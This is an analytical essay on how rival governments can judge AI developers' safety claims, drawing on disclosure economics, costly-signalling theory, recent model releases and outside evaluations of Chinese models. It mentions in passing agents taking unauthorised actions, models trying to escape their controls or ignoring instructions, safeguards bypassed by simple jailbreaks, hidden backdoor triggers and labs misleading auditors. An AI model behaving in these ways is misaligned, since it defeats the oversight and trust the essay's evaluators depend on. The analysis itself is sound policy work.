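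Kydd's explanation is that Haig sympathised with Britain and would have said the same if Britain had been bluffing. Russia sided with Serbia, so it would have told Milosevic if it had thought NATO was bluffing. Both sides have the same reason to doubt a neutral mediator who only wants to avoid war, because the mediator gains whenever either side backs down. Kydd acknowledges that another scholar disputes his reading of the Serbian case, arguing that Russia no longer sided with Milosevic and that the threat of invasion was unimportant.

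Washington should give most weight to a favourable report on Plover if it comes from an evaluator that, like Britain, would suffer alongside the United States if the report were wrong. It should give less weight to a report from a country that is hosting US-China talks and badly wants them to succeed, even if that country is neutral. For the same reason, Beijing should be wary of a British report that clears an American model.

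Kydd (2006) adds that wanting to keep a reputation for honesty can offset limited bias. AISI's August report on unauthorised actions by agents running on American models embarrassed companies from an allied country. Such reports should make AISI's favourable findings more believable in Beijing.

The evaluator must also know something the two governments have not told it. Kydd points out that a party that would bluff to its opponent will also bluff to a mediator, so passing a claim through a third country does not make it more likely to be true. Washington has good reason to trust Britain, but Britain has no access to Chinese models before release, so it would know little more about Plover than Washington does.

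### Evidence that a sender can withhold but not fake

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk to verifiable disclosure. In verifiable disclosure, senders can withhold information but cannot lie about it. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began the study of such disclosure in separate 1981 papers. A published safety report usually falls between the two ends, since outsiders can check some of its figures but not others.

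If senders cannot lie, receivers should treat silence as a bad sign. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) found that buyers assume any product information a salesman withholds is unfavourable. This reasoning is called unraveling. Suppose many developers each hold a verified safety score, spread evenly between 0 and 100, and foreign governments trust each developer according to its score or, if it publishes none, the average score of the silent developers. If nobody publishes, that average is 50. Every developer above 50 then gains by publishing, which lowers the average among the silent to 25. Those between 25 and 50 then gain by publishing, and the average drops to 12.5. This continues until only a developer with a score of zero has no reason to publish. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, from Stanford, applies the same reasoning to students deciding whether to reveal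 their grades.

Washington could treat every missing result as a failed test if unraveling applied to AI. Unraveling requires that publishing has no drawbacks for the sender, that everyone knows the sender has the evidence, and that receivers interpret silence sceptically.

Publishing often does have a cost. Zhu (2015), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarises the best-known model of this, which the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia published in 1983. A manager releases information above a certain threshold and withholds it below, and the threshold exists because disclosure is costly. Let the cost be 10 points on the safety scale, perhaps because the report would help a competitor. Call the threshold T. Developers below T stay silent, so their average score is T/2, and this is how far receivers trust a silent developer. A developer exactly at T gets T − 10 by publishing and T/2 by staying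 silent, and must be indifferent between them:

T − 10 = T/2, so T = 20.

Every developer below 20 stays silent. Receivers no longer assume the worst about a silent developer, because silent developers average 10. In general, the threshold for publishing is twice the cost of publishing, and nobody publishes once that cost reaches 50.

The sender may also have nothing to publish. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information they could release without harming the business. In the classic answer, as Smith describes it, outsiders cannot tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news.

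Suppose publishing is free again, but half of all developers never ran the test. Their models are average, at 50, and they have no means of proving that they hold no result. The other half have scores and withhold those below T. Out of every 100 developers, 50 are silent because they have no score, and T/2 are silent because their score is low, with an average of T/2. Receivers trust the silent developers according to the average of the whole group, and the developer at the threshold must be indifferent between that and its own score:

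T = (50 × 50 + T/2 × T/2) ÷ (50 + T/2).

Multiplying out gives T² + 200T − 10,000 = 0, whose positive solution is T ≈ 41.4. Developers with scores below about 41 can stay silent and be mistaken for those that never ran the test. This is called pooling, in which different types of sender act alike and so reveal nothing about their type. About 71% of the silent developers have no result, and 29% have a bad one.

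| Situation | Developers with a score that stay silent | Average safety of all silent developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing is free and everyone has a score | Only those at 0 | 0 |
| Publishing costs 10 points | Those below 20 | 10 |
| Half of developers have no score | Those below about 41 | About 41 |
| Both obstacles at once | Those below about 52 | About 42 |

When both obstacles are present, which is closer to real life, more than half of the developers that have scores keep them private. Silence is then a mildly bad sign, since silent developers average below 50, but it is far from proof of a low score.

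A receiver can undo much of this by finding out whether a test took place. If only 10% of developers lacked a score, the threshold in Dye's model would drop from 41 to about 24. A Chinese developer that says nothing about its compulsory security assessment probably has a result, while one that says nothing about hacking may not have one. US officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations, so a missing CAISI report is not evidence about any one model.

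It is harder for outsiders to judge how much a sender would lose by disclosing. Smith notes that Verrecchia's model is often criticized for assuming this loss is the same for every sender. A leading laboratory probably has more to lose by publishing than a weak one, because its evidence would teach competitors more. Smith also describes a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer, in which an opponent is more likely to take harmful action the better the news it hears. In some outcomes of that model, only firms with middling news disclose it. So a leading laboratory that says nothing may have very good results or very bad ones.

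Announcing good news can itself raise suspicion. To (2005) shows that if fairly mediocre senders can also earn a piece of good news, the worst of them have the most reason to announce it. The paper looks for this effect in whether university teachers call themselves "Dr" or "Professor" in their voicemail greetings. If a developer heavily publicizes passing an easy test, foreign readers may infer that it has nothing better to report. This problem disappears if a third party releases the result or a law requires everyone to release it.

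Unraveling also depends on receivers being suspicious enough, and often they are not. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple game in which senders chose what to disclose. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were too trusting about what they had not seen unless they got repeated feedback. Governments rarely get feedback on a rival's AI safety claims. Officials in Washington and Beijing tend to distrust each other, but an official who dismisses a rival's statements could still fail to notice which result is missing from a long report.

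Companies volunteer bad news more often than these models predict. Smith suggests several reasons, including that managers may want a reputation for openness or may fear lawsuits if they delay. Anthropic's disclosure of incidents involving its own AI models could have a similar motive. Readers abroad can learn from such an admission, but it does not prove the company has admitted everything.

### When the news is a warning

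A developer may want to look safe, but it may also want to convince a rival that danger is close. The rival then has to consider whether the developer is exaggerating. The Chinese foreign ministry voiced this kind of suspicion when it complained of "fearmongering" about Dario Amodei's essay in September.

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, studies two competing laboratories. Each has a private system that gives early warning of a dangerous development, and each must decide whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

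The first result is what the paper calls a hysteresis trap. In physics, hysteresis means that a system stays as it was after the conditions around it have changed. Each laboratory fears losing its place in the race, so it waits for too high a level of risk before acting. Suppose, with invented figures, that either laboratory would start the project at a 30% risk of catastrophe if it had no competitor, but waits for 70% in a race. Evidence that convinces both of them that the risk is 50% then changes nothing, and better evidence would help only if it pushed the estimate past 70%.

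*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another model of an AI race, reaches a similar conclusion about a limited disaster. In the model, such a disaster makes the competitors more worried but does not change the race unless it is bad enough to bring in liability rules or other measures that change what they stand to win or lose. People often expect a disaster of this kind, a "Chernobyl moment" for AI, to bring rivals together.

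Something like the trap was visible in September 2026. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" and at the same time raised serious unresolved questions about the safety of AI that helps build its successors. Two days later, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause." He did not address the strength of the evidence. The episode fits the model, but he could have given the same answer if he simply disbelieved the warnings. Axios also points out that the laboratories have issued such warnings for years while their business has grown enormously, which gives a rival another reason for doubt.

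The ICML paper's second result is that a laboratory can undermine trust in shared evidence by disclosing it selectively to make a warning look more severe. In an invented example, a test gives an alarming result 60% of the time if the danger is real and 10% of the time if it is not, and a rival initially puts the probability of danger at 20%. If the laboratory runs the test once and reports an alarming result, the rival should raise its estimate to 60%. But suppose the laboratory runs ten independent tests of this kind and shows only the most alarming result. Even with no danger, at least one would look alarming about 65% of the time. A rival that knows this should raise its estimate only to about 28%.

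If the rival only suspects selection, its belief should fall between 28% and 60%. The suspicion also hurts a laboratory that ran only one test, because the rival cannot tell it apart from one that picked its worst result.

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) argues that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. This is probably because the rival would soon discover any exaggeration. Beijing cannot check an American report that a closed American model tried to escape its controls, but it can check a report that a certain training method produces models that try to escape, if the report describes the method well enough for a Chinese laboratory to repeat the experiment. Such a description might also help the rival build better models, however, and the paper argues that a warning the rival believes may even speed up the rival's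 AI development.

Rivals do not yet have mature ways to check each other's evidence without handing over their models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists secure infrastructure for outside scrutiny as a research direction.

### Questions for a safety report from abroad

A published safety report from a rival state will mix cheap talk with figures that somebody could check, and it will have gaps. These questions help a reader decide how far each part should change their mind:

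1. Would a developer with an unsafe model have published the same sentence? For a general commitment to safety the answer is almost always yes, and the reader can skip it. For a score on a named test, it depends on the next question.
2. Who could expose a false figure? Anyone can rerun a test on an open-weight model. For a closed one, look for an outside evaluator with access and the freedom to publish disagreements.
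3. How many tests did the developer run, and did it choose them before it saw the results? A report that gives only the passes, with no total, deserves a heavy discount. So does a warning that rests on one striking episode.
4. What did the developer's previous report contain that this one leaves out? If a company published a hacking score in spring and drops it in autumn, it probably has a newer score, and it was willing to bear the cost of publishing the last one. Both innocent explanations for silence have become weaker.
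5. How little could the developer have disclosed? Full transcripts of a cyberattack test might help an attacker or a competitor, but a bare pass or fail gives away much less. If even that is missing, secrecy is a poor excuse.
6. Did someone else impose the silence? A classification rule that covers every developer says nothing about any one of them. A redaction that the developer chose may say something.
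7. What does the sender want the reader to do? A company seeking customers gains by looking safe, and one seeking restrictions on its competitors may gain by making the technology look dangerous. Statements that work against the sender's aim deserve more weight.
8. If the report cites an official approval or a foreign evaluator, did that body run its own tests, and when did it last publish a finding its own side disliked?

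## Judging costly signals

Plover's developer can also support its safety claim with a costly signal, an action that a careless developer would find too expensive to take. A plumber does this by guaranteeing the pipes for ten years, since a careless plumber would expect to pay for more repairs than a careful one. Little's *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* gives five reasons to listen to someone who is obviously trying to persuade, one of which is that some messages are easier to send for people who have good news.

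### When a signal separates the types

A signal is separating if careful developers send it and careless ones do not, which lets a foreign government tell them apart. Two conditions have to hold:

- The careful developer's cost is no greater than its gain from being believed.
- The careless developer's cost is greater than its own gain from being believed.

Suppose Plover's developer promises to pay for any damage Plover does to outsiders' networks. A careful developer expects this promise to cost 4 units of money, and a careless one expects it to cost 12. Foreign trust is worth 10 units to either. The careful developer gains 6 by making the promise. The careless one would lose 2, so it doesn't make the promise, and Washington can infer from the promise that the developer is careful.

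Now suppose trust is worth 30 to the careless developer, perhaps because it would keep regulators away from a model the company rushed to market. The careless developer then gains 18 by making the promise, so both types make it, which is called pooling. The promise therefore doesn't change Washington's estimate of which type it is facing.

A bigger promise does not help here. If the developer offered to pay two and a half times the damage, the promise would cost a careful developer 10 and a careless one 30. The careless developer would just break even, and a larger promise would cost the careful one more than trust is worth to it. If both costs grow in proportion, no size of signal will work unless the ratio of the careless developer's cost to the careful one's is higher than the ratio of their gains from being trusted. In this example both ratios are three.

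If trust became worth 30 to both types, tripling the promise would raise the costs to 12 and 36 and separate the two types again. So Washington would have to ask for a larger signal if it offered to relax chip controls in return.

A signal's expense alone does little to prove that a developer is careful. A new safety laboratory costs a careless company as much as a careful one, so if both gain equally from being trusted, either both will find it worth building or neither will. A signal can also be too expensive for anyone to send. If the promise cost even a careful developer 11, nobody would make it, and Washington could infer nothing from its absence.

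### Four kinds of cost

After 1945 the United States had to convince other countries that it would go to war to defend distant interests. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) recounts the economist Thomas Schelling's argument that a state could make such commitments more credible by tying its own hands. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes tying hands, where leaders create a cost that they will suffer later if they break their word, from sinking costs, where they bear the cost immediately, for example by mobilizing troops.

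Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that these methods differ in when the sender incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what the sender does next. That makes four combinations. Fearon had left out two of them, which Quek named installment costs and reducible costs.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on keeping its word? | AI example | Main weakness |
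|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it breaks its word | A contract with a large penalty for releasing a model that failed an outside test | Nobody may notice the breach or collect the penalty |
| Sunk | Now | No | A launch held back for three months | A careless developer may be able to afford it too |
| Installment | Later | No | Outside audits every quarter for five years | The developer may stop the audits |
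| Reducible | Now | Yes, the sender recovers the cost if it keeps its word | Money in escrow, held by a third party until the developer has kept its promise | The deposit may be too small, or come back too soon |

Many real signals combine several kinds of cost. If the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend the host country, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. Quek adds that a state that has only announced a base has not yet sunk anything. Similarly, a company that announces a three-month launch delay has promised an installment cost, but it can end the delay early and doesn't sink the full cost until the three months have passed.

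Ongoing audits have this problem for years. One of METR's critics pointed out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, so a foreign reader should count the audits that have taken place and discount the planned ones. Quek suggests backing such installments by tying one's hands, which an AI company could do by signing a contract that makes it expensive to dismiss the auditors.

Reducible costs include more than deposits. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel at the Guantánamo base. The evacuation had an immediate cost, but it also left the United States with less to lose in a war, which made its threat to fight more believable. An AI developer could do something similar by building a weaker, well-tested model for customers to use if it has to withdraw a stronger, dangerous one. The developer would pay for the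 extra model now, but would lose less if it later had to keep its promise to withdraw the dangerous model.

Quek also tested how people react to each kind of cost. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read about a country, X, that threatens war unless a rival leaves a disputed territory. Each read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 to 6. The table gives the average ratings.

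| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low cost made the threat more credible only when X could recover it. For the other three kinds of cost, the low-cost threat was rated slightly less credible than the one with no cost, though these differences could be due to chance. Fearon suspected that a half-hearted signal might reveal a lack of resolve. If foreign officials react in the same way, a developer that delays its launch by a week may gain no more trust than one that doesn't delay at all.

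The participants were ordinary Americans judging a threat, whereas a safety claim is a reassurance read by officials. The wording also made a large difference. Average ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 across the four versions in which X sent no costly signal.

### The first application to AI

In *Decoding Intentions*, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner apply Quek's four kinds of cost to AI. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published the paper in October 2023, when costly signals had received little attention in AI policy. Its examples of tied hands include public commitments to test models. Sunk costs include licensing rules and large investments in testing facilities, and installment costs include tools that keep account of the chips in data centres. Investment in models that are easier to interpret is a reducible cost.

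A public commitment to test models constrains a company only if someone will punish it for skipping the tests. A testing facility is a weak signal because it costs careful and careless governments about the same. The chip accounts are more promising because a developer hiding a large training run would have more to fear from them than one with nothing to hide.

The brief was also one of the first to consider companies, and not just governments, as senders of signals. One of its three case studies covers the release of large language models, including Anthropic's decision to delay its chatbot Claude. CSET warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that officials may misread a signal if they lack the context. It also argues that commitments are more credible when public and private leaders send compatible messages. In 2026 their messages often conflicted. A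 Chinese official could see American laboratories call for a slower pace in September, but also hear the US Treasury Secretary rule out a pause.

Beijing may not distinguish between an American company's signals and Washington's anyway. According to research by Xiao, cited in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), Chinese military researchers consistently connected Google DeepMind's abilities with American state power after the company's AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at the board game Go. If Beijing distrusts Washington, it could therefore give a careful company less credit than it deserves. It could also credit Washington for caution that Washington had no part in.

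### When the sender may soon be much stronger

Patell and Guest study a situation in which a state could gain enormously by deceiving a rival. In their scenario, the United States is on course to build AI powerful enough to dominate every other state, or its rivals think it is. Those rivals might attack first because they fear for their survival, so the United States wants to convince them that it would never use such AI to threaten their existence. Patell and Guest think it far from clear that AI could give any country this much power, but a rival might act on the fear.

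The first difficulty with costly signals is the power shift problem, in which a cost that looks large today may be trivial to a country that has gained overwhelming power. Suppose a preventive war would cost each side 10. An aggressive United States would gain 100 by dominating China, while a restrained one would gain nothing from it. In this example, China attacks if the United States sends no signal.

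Washington now considers permanently giving up 8 to show restraint. A restrained government would do this, because losing 8 is better than losing 10 in a war. An aggressive government would do it even more readily, since it would end up with 100 − 8 = 92. The gesture would deter an aggressive government only if it required giving up more than 110, but a restrained government would refuse to give up more than 10. At any amount in between, only an aggressive government would make the gesture. Sunk costs therefore cannot distinguish restrained governments from aggressive ones. Installment costs fail for the same reason, because the sender bears them whether or not it attacks later.

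A penalty that applies only if the United States attacks would work differently. If it is at least 100, even an aggressive government gains nothing by attacking. Both types would accept the penalty to avoid a war, so Beijing still could not tell which type it faced, but it would no longer need to, because neither type would gain by attacking. Tied hands and reducible costs can both work this way if they are large enough.

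Escrow is the most concrete version of this. Patell and Guest find three difficulties with it: how large the deposit should be, when to return it, and how to stop a much stronger United States from taking it back by force. If the deposit comes back on a fixed date, an aggressive government can wait until then to act. One of their solutions is to keep a large number of American AI chips in another country indefinitely. American companies could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Patell and Guest consider such mechanisms speculative and far outside what Washington would accept today.

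Their second difficulty is the type shift problem, which is that a restrained government may become aggressive, through an election or because power changes its aims. Let p be the probability of this. If Beijing attacks now, it loses the cost of war, c. If it waits, it risks the much larger loss from being dominated, V. It holds back only if

p × V ≤ c, or p ≤ c/V.

If Beijing's loss would be 10 from war and 200 from domination, it will tolerate at most a 5% chance that American intentions change. That standard is hard for the United States to meet, since it holds a presidential election every four years. The 2024 Geneva talks lapsed after a change of president.

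Patell and Guest are less pessimistic about the likely situation than about this extreme one. Real rivals would be unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States will get it, and how the United States would use it. A modest reassurance might then be enough to prevent an attack.

### What carries over to safety claims

Patell and Guest study a promise not to attack, where lying could win world domination. A false safety claim rarely offers that much. But a careless developer may expect that skipping safety work will let it build much more powerful AI before its rivals. A few months without foreign pressure could then be worth far more to it than what it would lose from a delay. This matches the earlier example, in which trust was worth 30 to the careless type and the signal failed.

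The type shift problem applies to promises about future conduct, such as keeping Plover's filters running or disclosing any stronger model. It doesn't affect the claim that the tested version of Plover cannot break into a well-defended network, because that version's weights stay the same when the company gets a new chief executive.

Penalties are harder to apply to safety claims than to attacks, because an attack is usually obvious but a skipped test may never be discovered. If a developer saves 10 by skipping a test and has a one-in-five chance of being caught, the penalty has to exceed 50 to deter it. If the chance were one in two, the penalty would only have to exceed 20. Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, proposes a global system of rewards for whistleblowers who expose false claims, for instance by revealing that a laboratory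 deceptively chose which model to show its auditors. He bases the proposal on the bounties that the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays for reports of financial fraud. He acknowledges that such rewards could encourage disinformation and put whistleblowers in danger, especially in military projects.

A government that promises restraint usually knows whether it intends to attack, but a careless developer may sincerely think it is careful. Such a developer would expect its safety promise to cost 4 and would make it, although the true cost is 12. A costly signal is evidence of what the developer believes about its model, so a foreign government still needs some reason to think that the developer has examined the model closely enough to know whether it is safe.

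### Whether publics punish broken promises

A public promise ties a leader's hands only if someone will punish the leader for breaking it. Political scientists call the resulting loss of support or reputation an audience cost. The evidence that audience costs matter is mixed and comes mostly from threats of war. Quek cites survey experiments in which tied hands made threats more credible, but also Trachtenberg's 2012 study of a dozen great-power crises, which found little sign that audience costs were crucial in any of them. Other research that Quek cites suggests that leaders of authoritarian states can face audience costs too, so an analyst should not assume that Chinese leaders can break public promises without consequences.

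Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei, set in East Asia, which concluded that the prospect of reputational damage can make assurances credible. But they doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. Foreign governments can punish a broken promise only if the country that broke it still needs something from them.

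None of these studies tested an AI safety promise, and the public's reaction to a broken one would probably depend on who was hurt. If an American company released a dangerous model after promising not to, Americans would be among its victims and might well be angry. If it broke a promise to show its test results to Chinese evaluators, few Americans would mind, and some would approve. A Chinese company that broke a promise to American evaluators might get the same reaction at home. Safety promises are therefore most credible to a rival when breaking them would also endanger the sender's own public, and when that public would find out.

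Customers and employees can also be an audience. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models and not push the frontier of AI capabilities. It later released models that it described as at the frontier. An impression is weaker than a formal promise, so this is not a clear case of a broken commitment. But if the post is right, the company's intentions changed as it grew, and it suffered little as a result. By August 2026 it was preparing for an expected public share sale.

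### Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public because it was so good at hacking. Selected organisations got access through Project Glasswing. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes this as caution, meant to give defenders a head start before less responsible developers had similar models. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says the caution may be justified but finds "elements of a publicity stunt". It compares the decision to OpenAI's in 2019 to promote GPT-2 while withholding it as too dangerous. Dong, writing from Beijing, saw access as divided along geopolitical lines.

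All three readings could be partly right, so it is more useful to ask what Anthropic lost through the restriction and whether a careless company would have accepted that loss. Anthropic mainly lost nine weeks of general sales. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a public model of the same class with added safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that in under three months Anthropic had gone from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version.

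The restriction also brought in some money. About 150 organisations received the preview, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). Anthropic set participants a price of $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. It also committed $100 million in usage credits, though providing that usage probably cost it less. The company also gained publicity and introductions to potential large customers. If it was short of computing power at the time, it may have given up very few sales.

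A careless company with the same model might also have restricted it, for the publicity or because it feared lawsuits after the first big attack. Suppose a careful developer would restrict such a model 90% of the time and a careless one 60% of the time. An official in Beijing who had thought the two equally likely should then be 60% confident that Anthropic is careful. The restriction is better evidence that Anthropic considered the model dangerous, because a weaker model would have been worth more on general sale than restricted.

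The later release gives some support to the exclusion reading. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 at first gave worse answers to requests about building highly capable AI without telling the user. After protests, Anthropic changed it to refuse such requests or pass them to a weaker model, and to tell the user either way. Because a limit on AI research also protects Anthropic's lead, it is much weaker evidence of concern for safety than a limit on hacking, which protects the public.

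### OpenAI's pause

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said that it was pausing some work on its models, and that it was slowing the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in its own safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that four days earlier Anthropic had said it did not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest report.

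This pause was probably a stronger signal than the Mythos restriction. OpenAI was preparing for its own expected share sale, and its closest competitor had just announced that it would carry on, so every week of delay risked losing customers. OpenAI was also acting on a threshold it had published in advance. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. In her view, pacing means allowing "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, however long that takes.

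But OpenAI also gained from the pause. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom, who considers the effort legitimate, argued that more researchers would have left without a pause. A careless company would also benefit greatly from keeping them. Outsiders could not see which work had stopped. On the same day, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework that contained the threshold, and a rule that a company can rewrite binds it only weakly.

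Both companies also faced a federal review whose details were secret. If officials would have held Astra back anyway, OpenAI gave up nothing extra by delaying it, so the delay gave Beijing more information about the American government than about the company.

Anthropic's decision to continue is weak evidence of carelessness, because a careful developer with better safeguards would also have continued. To tell whether Anthropic was careless, a foreign reader would have to judge the safeguards.

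### Scoring a signal

Suppose Plover's developer announces that it will delay its foreign launch by three months. It also puts $500 million in escrow in Singapore. It will lose the deposit if, within two years, a panel of evaluators that both governments accept finds that Plover exceeds the permissions its users give it. An American analyst could score the offer as follows, with rough estimates in place of the invented figures:

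1. Name the claim that the action supports. The deposit concerns Plover's tendencies. It has no bearing on whether the company is hiding a stronger model.
2. Break the action into its costs. The delay is an installment cost until it has happened and a sunk cost afterwards. The deposit is a reducible cost.
3. Subtract what the sender gets back or would have lost anyway. The delay loses $90 million in sales but brings publicity worth $30 million, so its net cost is $60 million. If a regulator had ordered the delay, it would count for nothing.
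4. Estimate the cost to each type, including the chance of detection. A careful developer sees a 2% risk of losing the deposit, which adds $10 million and makes $70 million in total. A careless one thinks Plover has an 80% chance of misbehaving and the panel a 50% chance of catching it. That is a 40% risk, which adds $200 million and makes $260 million.
5. Compare these costs with the gains. If foreign trust is worth $150 million to either type, the offer separates them. The delay alone would not, since it costs both $60 million. If trust were worth $400 million to the careless type, the deposit would have to exceed $850 million. A careful developer could still accept that, because its expected cost would be only about $77 million.
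6. Check whether the developer is in a position to know its own type. If it has hardly tested Plover, it may think its risk is 2% when it is really 40%. Ask for the test records before giving the deposit much weight.
7. Set an expiry date. Score the signal again if the company changes its leaders, rewrites the terms or trains a much more capable model, and in any case before the deposit goes back.
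8. Turn the result into probabilities. The estimates in steps 3 to 5 could be wrong, so the analyst should not jump to certainty. If three in four careful developers would make this offer and one in four careless ones would make it too, a prior of 50% rises to 75%.

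## Finding out without the rival's consent

An American agency that doubts Plover's developer can test the models the company has released and watch for signs of models it has kept to itself, without waiting for a better signal. Testing gives fairly good answers about the released models, but watching gives much weaker answers about the others, especially when it turns up nothing.

### Downloaded weights and paid access

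The developer of an open-weight model never learns what a tester asked and cannot change the model during testing. The tester can repeat an experiment on the same version a year later, study the model's internal workings, or remove its safeguards to see what a criminal could get from it. Removing the safeguards from one recent Chinese model costs a few thousand dollars in computing, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which, with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, investigated American companies' use of Chinese models.

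Most outsiders can use a closed model only through a paid account, where filters can hide what the model can do. The developer can read the questions, close the account or replace the model without notice. It could also give a better-behaved version to an account it suspects of belonging to a foreign government. But unlike a downloaded model, a paid account shows the service as customers get it, including the filters.

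For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model, made by the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), and ran it on its own servers. CAISI warns that tests through Z.ai's online service might give different results, especially for security and safeguards. GLM-5.2 also scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai supplies, so a careless tester could make a rival's model look weaker than it is.

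CAISI measured the abilities of American closed models using versions without their outer filters, which ordinary customers cannot get. A Chinese institute with a paid account would have to test the filtered versions, so it would probably underestimate what the models can do.

Testers sometimes have to assess Chinese models without the weights. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, before the weights were due. Because of K3's hosting arrangements, the two institutes ran only selected tests, and their overall estimate of its hacking ability rests on a single benchmark. UK AISI planned to test K3 as it does other open-weight models once the weights were public.

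Even testers who have a model's weights can miss some of its behaviour. The House committee warns that Chinese models may differ from American ones in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect. One possibility is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A tester who does not know the trigger could run thousands of tests without seeing the behaviour.

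### Recent results on Chinese models

In early December, the newest Chinese model on the evaluation list of NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. CAISI found in September that it was better at cyberattacks than any earlier open-weight model, the House committee reports. Other testers have examined it too:

- The security firm Irregular had it attempt 13 multi-stage cyberattacks in simulation. It completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result for an openly available model. In separate tests it repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).
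- Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, got past its safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The team works for Anthropic, one of Z.ai's competitors.
- Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3 had more than twice its predecessor's ability to develop attack code, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

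Irregular's finding about ignored instructions is evidence about the model's tendencies, and most of the other results concern capability or safeguards.

CAISI's July report on that predecessor, GLM-5.2, gives a fuller set of scores. The table shows some of them, in percent.

| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turning known flaws in Chrome's code into attacks | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
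| CTF-Archive | Hard hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another programming language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in real software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

GLM-5.2 was close to the American models on science questions and far behind on hacking. It refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that asked it to develop an attack step by step. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

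Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench in the joint test, against 24% for GLM-5.2. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the same benchmark. The gap between GLM-5.2's two scores is larger than CAISI's stated error of 0.9, so small differences between models may reflect the set-up. The difference between K3 and the best American models was larger. They gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks on average, and K3 did so in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders.

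Testers often summarize such results as how many months a Chinese model trails the leaders. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, and UK AISI put it about five months behind. The two figures need not conflict, because CAISI's covers many fields and UK AISI's covers specific hacking skills. Both institutes put GLM-5.2 about four months behind in hacking ability.

Sources disagree about how far behind GLM-5.3 is. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on an index from the research group Epoch AI. The House committee says that nobody can still assume a safe six-month gap in cybersecurity, and cites Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 builds attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, a model from April. An official who hears that a rival is "six months behind" should ask which tests the number is based on.

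### Disputes about method and motive

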